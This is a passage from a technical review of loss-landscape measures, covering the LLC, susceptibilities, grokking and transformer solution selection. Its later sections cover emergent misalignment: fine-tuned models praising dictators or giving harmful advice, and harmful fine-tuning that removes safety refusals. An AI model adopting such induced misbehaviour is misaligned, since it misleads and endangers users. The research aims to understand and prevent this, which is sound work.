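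One-layer networks never learned Nested, two-layer networks tended towards it, and three-layer networks varied widely. Weight decay made Equal-Count more common in one- and three-layer networks, but Nested more common in two-layer networks. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, could change a network's score by more than 90 points. The Bayesian posterior depends on neither, so at best the LLC could predict how often networks learn each rule, not which rule a particular run will learn.

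Li and colleagues also found a predictor that doesn't use the loss landscape. In some networks, an attention head at the end of the string separates the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from the rest. They looked for such heads using only familiar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the excluded strings, and 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had one. The head needn't carry out the rule. In networks with the most common type of head, replacing the attention patterns with uniform attention made the networks follow Nested more closely. This method predicts what a finished network will do, whereas the LLC is supposed to predict which network training will produce.

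### Susceptibilities

Wang and Murfet used the bracket task to test whether changing the LLCs of the two solutions changes which rule networks learn. They needed to know how each training example affects each LLC, and estimated this with susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how an average over the posterior responds to a little extra weight on one example. For an example x and a solution θ*, it is

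χₓ = −Cov[L(θ) − L(θ*), ℓₓ(θ) − L(θ)]

Here ℓₓ is the loss on x, and the covariance is over parameters sampled near θ*, as in the LLC estimate. The susceptibility is positive if the loss on x tends to be comparatively low where the overall loss is high. Extra weight on x then makes parameters with high overall loss more probable, which raises the average loss.

Wang and Murfet take a positive susceptibility to mean that extra weight on x will raise the LLC. This is only approximately right, because the susceptibility formula tracks the loss on the original data, while the LLC on the new data depends on the new loss. Suppose the overall loss is ½w² and the loss on x is 1.5w². With nβ = 100 and no spring, the susceptibility is −0.0001. But any mixture of the two losses is still quadratic, so the LLC stays at ½.

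To favour Nested, they wanted to lower the LLC at Nested solutions and raise it at Equal-Count ones. If the susceptibilities at the two solutions are equally large overall and unrelated to each other, the smallest change in the data that does this is

change in the weight of x ∝ χₓ(Equal-Count) − χₓ(Nested)

Reversing the sign favours Equal-Count. The researchers measured susceptibilities for 1,024 random training examples in 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They compared the averages for the three networks that scored highest on the excluded strings (all about 91%) with those for the three that scored lowest (between 0% and 11%).

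Two kinds of incorrect string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", would be correct without the last two closing brackets, and had high susceptibilities in the Nested networks. "Almost equal" strings, such as "))(())", had high susceptibilities in the Equal-Count networks. They have two brackets too many of one kind, and the closing brackets are ahead at least as often as the opening ones. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so adding more of them gives no evidence about which rule is right.

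### Retraining on modified data

Wang and Murfet generated new strings of each kind and used them to replace randomly chosen incorrect ones, rather than reweighting individual examples. For one new dataset, they removed 36,600 of the original 100,000 incorrect strings and added two copies each of 18,300 almost nested strings. For the other, they removed 67,100 and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings.

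Almost nested strings are only about 0.5% of random strings, but they made up about 37% of the incorrect examples in the new dataset. The share of almost equal strings rose from about 4% to about 71%.

Wang and Murfet measured the LLCs of 15 existing three-layer networks on each dataset and trained 100 new networks on each. The last column gives the new networks' mean accuracy on the excluded strings, where 0 means Equal-Count and 1 means Nested.

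| Training data | LLC of Equal-Count networks | LLC of Nested networks | Mean accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | almost unchanged | much higher | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | lower | lower by a larger amount | 0.497 |

As planned, the almost nested strings raised the LLC of the Nested networks, and all 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet had chosen the almost equal strings to raise the LLC of the Equal-Count networks, but these strings lowered it for both kinds. They lowered it more for the Nested networks, so the gap still moved in favour of Nested, and the retrained networks also shifted towards Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may fail for changes this large. The prediction could also be wrong for small changes, because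 a susceptibility isn't exactly the derivative of the LLC.

A mean of 0.497 doesn't imply that half the networks learned Nested, since many networks follow neither rule exactly.

### Whether the LLC decided the outcome

The retraining experiments are strong evidence that examples on which both rules agree can determine which rule a network learns. They also show that susceptibilities can help find such examples. The evidence that the LLC was responsible is weaker.

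The most direct test would use the original dataset. Most networks trained on it learned Equal-Count, so if a low LLC decides the outcome, Equal-Count should have had the lower LLC there. Wang and Murfet plot the LLCs on this dataset, but they don't discuss which rule had the lower one or use it to predict which rule most networks would learn.

The mixture of outcomes on the original data is also hard to explain with the LLC alone. With 200,000 examples and equal loss, an LLC gap of 1 gives posterior odds of 200,000 to 1. Odds of 2 to 1 would require a gap of only about 0.06, or a larger gap that other terms in the free energy happened to cancel. More likely, SGD doesn't sample from the posterior here, and the initial weights and data order push each run towards one rule or the other.

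Wang and Murfet report no control datasets for this task. They could have replaced the same numbers of incorrect strings with random ones, or with near misses that had no marked difference in susceptibility. Without these controls, we can't tell how much of the effect came from choosing strings by susceptibility and how much from filling the dataset with copies of difficult examples.

The added strings could also have worked by changing how easily gradient descent learns each rule. Suppose a network has begun to track both the total count and the positions where closing brackets are ahead. In an almost nested string, closing brackets are ahead only at the last two positions, so tracking positions gives little information beyond the total count. In an almost equal string, the total is off by only two, but closing brackets are ahead for much of the string, so the positions give a clearer signal.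 Gradient descent would then favour counting on the dataset with almost nested strings and nesting on the one with almost equal strings. This explanation fits both results without the LLC, but it was made after the fact. It also may not be a true rival to the LLC explanation, because an example that a rule only just gets right could both slow the learning of that rule and raise its LLC.

The LLC estimates may also have partly measured ordinary sharpness. Wang and Murfet used nβ = 100 and a spring strength of γ = 500, which puts the dividing line in the previous section's formula at a curvature of 5. Directions below that line contribute to the estimate roughly in proportion to their curvature, as they do to the trace of the Hessian. Networks that fit their training data this well probably have few curvatures above 5. If so, the trace might have predicted the effects of the new datasets equally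 well.

A better test would use the LLC to predict, before training, how often networks with different depths and amounts of weight decay learn Nested. The prediction would have to reproduce the finding that weight decay favours Nested in two-layer networks and Equal-Count in three-layer ones.

### Reweighting repeated phrases

Wang and Murfet also used susceptibilities to control the formation of an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated phrases. For example, after "the cat" has appeared once, the circuit predicts "cat" the next time "the" appears. In a language model with three million parameters and 16 attention heads, they computed one susceptibility for each pair of token and head. The second principal component of these susceptibilities identified tokens in repeated phrases. They then changed the weight of these tokens in the training loss and trained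 four models with each weighting.

When the most strongly marked tokens had a weight of zero, the circuit hardly formed. With a weight of 2 or 4, it formed sooner and more strongly than usual. Models trained with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, compared with one or sometimes two in ordinary training.

This confirms that susceptibilities can identify data related to a particular circuit, but it provides little evidence about selection by the LLC. We wouldn't expect a model to learn to continue repeated phrases if it got no training signal from them, and the experiment didn't compare two solutions with equal loss. Calculating the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

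### A learning-coefficient account of grokking

Grokking also involves different solutions that fit the same training data. The experiments described earlier changed the weight decay or used SAM. Cullen and colleagues instead propose that the network first reaches a memorizing solution with a high LLC and later moves to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. They use the LLC to identify which solution has the higher posterior probability, and attribute the timing of the move to the optimizer.

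Cullen and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units, which square their inputs, on 40% of the additions modulo 53. Averaged over 100 runs, training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy stayed low for a long time. The estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed. They estimated the LLC from the training data alone, so it could be used to detect the transition without a validation set.

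The trace of the Hessian rose and fell at about the same times as the LLC. After the network had generalized, the trace began to rise again, but the LLC kept falling until it levelled off. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that still mattered. This divergence is the best evidence here that the two measures capture different things. With these settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 5), the LLC estimator treats curvatures well below about 0.17 much as the trace does, which may partly explain why the two agreed earlier.

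The proposed ordering of the LLCs doesn't follow from the paper's own formulas. For a memorizing solution, Cullen and colleagues assume that only the output layer learns. With p as the modulus and K as the number of hidden units, its LLC then lies between

p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2

For a generalizing solution that uses all its hidden units, the formula from the previous section gives

K(3p − 1)/2

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing solution's LLC is between about 2,800 and 27,100. The generalizing solution's is higher, at about 80,900, contrary to the proposed explanation. A generalizing solution with fewer distinct units could still have the lower LLC, but it could use at most 343 units to get below even the upper limit for memorization. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the memorizing formula ignores the hidden layer's parameters. The formulas therefore don't settle which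 solution has the lower LLC.

The estimates do support one prediction, that the final LLC grows in proportion to both the modulus and the number of hidden units. Their absolute size is much less informative, because changing the sampler's settings changed the estimate for the same trained network by orders of magnitude. Cullen and colleagues therefore kept the settings fixed and compared only relative values.

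Higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalization and lowered the peak LLC. Cullen and colleagues see this as consistent with their account but don't derive it from the theory. The learning rate can also affect the outcome in a way that doesn't involve the LLC. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) studied modular addition near the boundary between data that lead to generalization and data that lead to memorization, where both kinds of solution can exist. A small learning rate tended to keep a run in the basin of the generalizing solution, while a large one let it move to a solution that didn't generalize.

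### Transformers that generalize first and memorize later

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers that can generalize first and memorize later, the reverse of the order in grokking. Each input is a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights, called a task, stay the same within a sequence, and the transformer has to infer them from the earlier pairs to predict the next y. The training sequences use only M different tasks.

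A transformer can solve this problem with ridge regression, a standard method of fitting weights that works for any task, or it can memorize the M training tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the sequence so far. Memorizing gives a lower loss on the training tasks but does worse on new ones. Its advantage shrinks as M grows, because a large set of tasks covers the possible tasks more evenly.

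Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters, varying the number of training tasks. With up to 128 tasks, the transformers ended up memorizing the tasks. With 362 or more, they ended up close to ridge regression. With between 16 and 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again, so the transformers moved through a general solution before reaching a specialized one.

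The tradeoff between loss and LLC described in the previous section suggests an explanation. If ridge regression has a higher loss but a lower LLC, the posterior switches from it to memorizing when

(ln n)/n = (difference in loss)/(difference in LLC)

With an LLC gap of 50, a loss gap of 0.01 puts the switch at about 55,000 examples, and a loss gap of 0.001 delays it to about 670,000. Carroll and colleagues assume that something similar happens as training goes on. Their account has three cases:

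| Number of tasks | Memorizing compared with ridge regression | Expected course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, lower LLC | Straight to memorizing |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher LLC | Ridge regression, then memorizing |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | Ridge regression until training ends |

They checked these assumptions by measuring the loss and LLC of the fully trained transformers. As M grew, the loss gap shrank and the LLC of the memorizing transformers rose, passing that of ridge regression at about the values of M where the temporary ridge solution began to appear. This is better evidence that the LLC plays a role than a correlation with test error would be, because the account connects the loss and the LLC to a specific sequence of solutions.

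The match is incomplete because the explanation requires the estimated LLC of the memorizing transformers to keep growing, but it stopped rising once M exceeded 32. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these transformers only partly implemented the ideal memorizing method. They also measured the LLCs after training, so the result doesn't show that someone could have predicted the sequence from the LLC in advance.

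For any finite number of tasks M, the posterior should eventually shift away from ridge regression as the amount of data grows. In the experiments, transformers trained on many tasks never made this shift. They may have needed more training or more parameters, or SGD may follow a different rule from the posterior. Carroll and colleagues couldn't determine which explanation was right.

Their tradeoff also doesn't explain why generalization is delayed in grokking. If the memorizing and generalizing solutions have equal loss and the generalizing one has the lower LLC, the leading terms of the free energy favour the generalizing solution from the start. Carroll and colleagues note that smaller terms could make the posterior shift from memorizing to generalizing, but nobody has shown that those terms determine when a network trained with SGD begins to generalize.

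## Which behaviour a fine-tuned language model adopts

Researchers knew in advance which competing rules the small transformers in the previous section might learn. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller dataset, also raises the question of which behaviour a model will adopt, but the possible behaviours are less clearly defined. A model trained on harmful medical answers could learn only to give bad medical advice, but often it also misbehaves elsewhere, for instance by praising dictators in reply to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

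Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The measured rates depend on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rates also change when a different judge model or threshold is used to score the same answers. Details of the training data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of the effect.

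### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow lesson

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why fine-tuning produces broad misalignment when narrow misalignment would be enough to fit the data. They trained a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

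Mixing in good advice from other domains didn't separate the two behaviours. The model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Diluting the bad advice 1:12 removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

loss on bad medical answers + k × KL divergence from the original model in other domains

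Here k sets the strength of the penalty. With a large enough k, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. A weaker penalty could merely hide the broad behaviour, and scaling up the changes to the model made it reappear.

They also obtained narrow models without a penalty by training repeatedly on very few distinct examples (about 4 for their smallest adapter and 15 to 25 for a larger one). These models gave bad medical advice much less often.

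### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions in three set-ups. In one, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations at layer 24. In the other two, they trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns two thin matrices A and B:

W = W₀ + AB

The rank, which is the number of columns in A, was 1 or 32.

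Their first measure, efficiency, is how low the training loss gets at a given parameter norm. They multiplied each solution by a range of factors and recorded its loss on the bad medical answers at each norm. The general solution consistently reached a lower loss, typically at a smaller norm.

Their second measure, stability, is how slowly the loss rises under noise. They replaced each vector or matrix x with

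x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where y is noise perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, then at ε = 0.1 the result keeps 99.5% of x and adds noise a tenth as long. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three set-ups.

Adapters have the same rescaling symmetry as the two-weight network, since multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 leaves AB unchanged. This rescaling doesn't change the result of the noise test if y is always as long as x, because the noise then scales with each matrix. At rank 32, though, one can also multiply a single column of A by a number and divide the matching row of B by the same number. If that column becomes much longer than the others, the noise added to the whole matrix grows and swamps the short columns, which changes the result.

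Neither kind of rescaling changes efficiency when it is measured with the norm of the product AB, but rescaling can change it when it is measured with the combined norm of the separate matrices. Soligo and colleagues refer to an "effective" norm, which suggests they used the norm of the product. A steering vector gave the same ranking and has no separate factors to rescale against each other, so rescaling is unlikely to explain the result.

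A more serious problem is that the two measures overlap. The noise is proportional to the solution's norm, and the narrow solutions tend to have larger norms. If one solution has 1.5 times the norm of another, the same ε moves it 1.5 times as far, and with equal curvature its loss rises 2.25 times as much. Some of the narrow solution's instability may therefore result only from its larger norm.

### Lower loss as the simpler explanation

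The general solution has a lower training loss, so gradient descent would favour it even without a preference for flatness or small norms. The loss gap also matters in the Bayesian account. With 6,000 examples, a gap of 0.01 per answer counts for as much as an LLC gap of about 7.

The general run's lower loss is also partly due to how the two runs were trained. The general run minimized only the loss on the medical answers, while the narrow run minimized that loss plus a penalty. One commenter on an early version of the work pointed out that adding a term should be expected to make the original loss worse. At the narrow solution, the gradients of the medical loss and the penalty cancel, so the solution usually isn't a minimum of the medical loss.

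When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow models became generally misaligned again. This suggests that no large barrier separates the two solutions, but it is only weak evidence that the narrow solution is sharp, because gradient descent moves down any slope, whether wide or narrow. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually produced the narrow solution. They also plotted the steering vector's training paths along three principal components, which accounted for 79% of the variation but weren't enough to reproduce the misaligned behaviour.

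Soligo and colleagues made both measurements after they knew which behaviour fine-tuning produces. In slides about the work, they say that the measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that they haven't validated the measures for prediction.

If broad misalignment were only one of several minima, training the model differently might lead to a milder one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, an ICML workshop paper. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice using 29 learning-rate schedules. The learning rate fell smoothly in some schedules and repeatedly rose and fell in others. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned.

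The largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but only about 1.5 to 4 points on sets of 200 or more. Chance alone would make the largest difference among hundreds of pairs greater than zero. On these larger sets, the correlation between training loss and alignment was 0.51 to 0.84, so runs that fitted the bad advice more closely tended to be more misaligned.

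This fits the simpler explanation but doesn't rule out a role for flatness. The runs had similar training curves, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues say they may not have found meaningfully different minima. They didn't measure sharpness, and they tested the schedules on one model and one dataset.

### Why broad misbehaviour might fit the data better

It is still surprising that a model can fit bad medical answers better by misbehaving everywhere. One hypothesis from the research team is that cross-entropy heavily penalizes the rare mistakes of a narrow solution, which has to recognize medical questions before giving bad advice. A general solution doesn't need to recognize them. For example, if a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.105. If a narrow model gives it 0.99 on 95% of the questions but only 0.01 on the 5% it fails to recognize, its average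 probability is higher, at 0.94, but its loss is also higher, at 0.24.

A commenter objected that language models are good at recognizing medical questions and could lean towards "yes" when unsure. The reply was that even slight doubt would force a narrow model to hedge where a general one wouldn't, as with a question about jaw pain, which might be medical or dental. This version of the hypothesis makes a testable prediction that a narrow model's confidence in bad advice will fall as questions become less clearly medical.

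Another commenter reported that changing a model's overall personality takes less data and training than teaching it an arbitrary conditional rule. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why bad medical advice and admiration for dictators belong to the same personality. The model probably learned that association in pretraining, since characters in human writing who do one kind of harm often do others.

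Nadaf found evidence that this link exists before fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model identical text, presented as coming from either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and recorded how its activations differed. The main directions of difference overlapped across four unrelated domains far more than expected by chance. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes the misbehaviour spread.

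He also tested whether fine-tuning moves so easily towards misalignment because the original model's loss is flat in that direction. He measured what power of distance a behavioural loss rises with, which is 2 for ordinary curvature and 4 for a loss like w⁴. The exponent was 2.001 along directions taken from the weight changes of misaligned models and 2.002 along random ones. The directions from misaligned models had about seven times as much total curvature as the random ones.

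Nadaf's result counts against a flat direction, but testing directions one at a time can miss a flat one. In the fruit model, for example, the exponent is 2 along each weight's axis, but the loss is constant along the diagonal. The result is also compatible with the stability that Soligo and colleagues measured. They added noise to the fine-tuned solution and tracked the loss on bad medical answers, while Nadaf measured curvature around the original model. If small changes in a direction have large effects on behaviour, that direction can be both steep in Nadaf's test and efficient in Soligo and colleagues' test.

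### Safety basins

Some researchers plot safety instead of training loss. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew random slices like those in the section on pictures, but plotted the attack success rate. This is the percentage of 80 harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. They scaled the directions layer by layer, much as filter normalization scales them filter by filter. In four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, safety stayed almost constant near the centre and then collapsed abruptly. The researchers called the safe region a safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) included random directions in the formal definition.

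Some of the flatness comes from the scoring. If a model refuses whenever refusal scores higher than compliance, refusal's lead could shrink from 5 to 1 without changing the plot. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge when they scored answers as right or wrong, but a smooth curve when they used the model's probabilities. They argue that scoring doesn't fully explain the basins, because the wording often changes inside them while the answer stays correct. They also found wider basins in larger models.

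Peng and colleagues proposed the average safety margin in random slices as a measure of how risky a model is to fine-tune. Llama 2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73, where higher means safer. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate on a set of 520 requests from 0.2% to 85.2% for Llama 2 and from 2.5% to 89.2% for Vicuna. The measure ranked the models correctly, but there were only two, and both lost nearly all their safety.

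### Random steps and chosen steps

Chen and colleagues compared the size of the basin with how far fine-tuning moves a model. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they put the basin's size at a standard deviation of 0.003 per parameter, which corresponds to a random step of length 251. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, moved the model by at most 3.14, and fine-tuning on harmful requests moved it by 0.071. They conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin.

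These lengths aren't comparable, because the random step is spread over 7 billion perpendicular directions and typically moves the model only about 0.003 along any one of them. The harmful fine-tuning moved it about 24 times that far along its own direction, and the Alpaca run about 1,000 times that far. Chen and colleagues' plots also show that direction matters, since the model lost its safety sooner along the Alpaca direction than along a random one, and its performance collapsed at the smallest plotted step along a direction chosen to do the most damage.

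*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging over directions, which hides rare sharp directions in random slices of the loss, also hides the rare directions that affect safety most. The curvatures here are the eigenvalues of F, the Fisher matrix for safe answers. If F has 100 eigenvalues of 1 and the rest are 0, a random step of length 1 in a 7-billion-parameter model raises the loss on safe answers by about 7 × 10⁻⁹. A step of the same length along one of those 100 directions raises it by 0.5, or 70 million times as much.

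Random steps do support one guarantee about every direction. Chen and colleagues use a theorem about models with random noise added to their weights. If such a model is safe on 90% of requests with noise of 0.003 per parameter, then after fine-tuning has moved the weights a distance D, with the same noise added, it is safe on at least

Φ(1.28 − D/0.003)

of them, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 61% for D = 0.003 but only 2% for D = 0.01. At 0.071, the distance of the harmful fine-tuning, the guarantee is practically zero.

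Robustness to noise can still help reduce forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained small language models and measured their loss on the original text. In an ordinary model, random noise of 0.005 per parameter raised this loss from 3.05 to 3.07. Fine-tuning on other web text raised it to 3.51, even though it moved the weights only a hundredth as far. In a model trained with noise in its weights, the same amount of fine-tuning raised the loss only from 3.11 to 3.15. Training with SAM at a large radius worked slightly better at this distance (3.08 to 3.10), but worse at the longest distances.

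A direction that looks safe at the start of fine-tuning may not stay safe. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is x + xy, and safety falls in proportion to y². At (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 0), so the first small step changes only x. After a short time t, x has fallen to about −t. Gradient descent then also increases y, which reaches about t²/2, so the drop in safety grows like t⁴. Springer and colleagues prove that early fine-tuning reduces safety at least this fast if the curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes the path towards directions to which safety is sensitive. They couldn't check this condition in language models because it required too much computation.

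They did measure how strongly the finished weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions of F. When they fine-tuned all the weights of two small models, this score separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. The relation was unclear with LoRA, the method used in the broad misalignment experiments described above. Calculating the score requires the finished weight changes, so it can help detect a problem before safety testing but not before fine-tuning.

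A gradient is available earlier, and Chen and colleagues plotted safety along the one for Betley's insecure code. They found a much narrower basin than along the gradient for secure code, while general knowledge held up equally well along both gradients. But their safety test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats weaker refusals as distinct from emergent misalignment. The plot therefore explains the broader misbehaviour less directly than Chen and colleagues suggest.

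Nadaf used the first step of fine-tuning to predict how much more probable misaligned answers would become relative to aligned ones. Across groups of prompts, his predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.77 to 0.80. Much of this correlation reflected the fact that answers to some groups shift more easily than others under any fine-tuning. The gradient for ordinary chat data pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than the gradient for insecure code did, so the method couldn't identify the more dangerous dataset.
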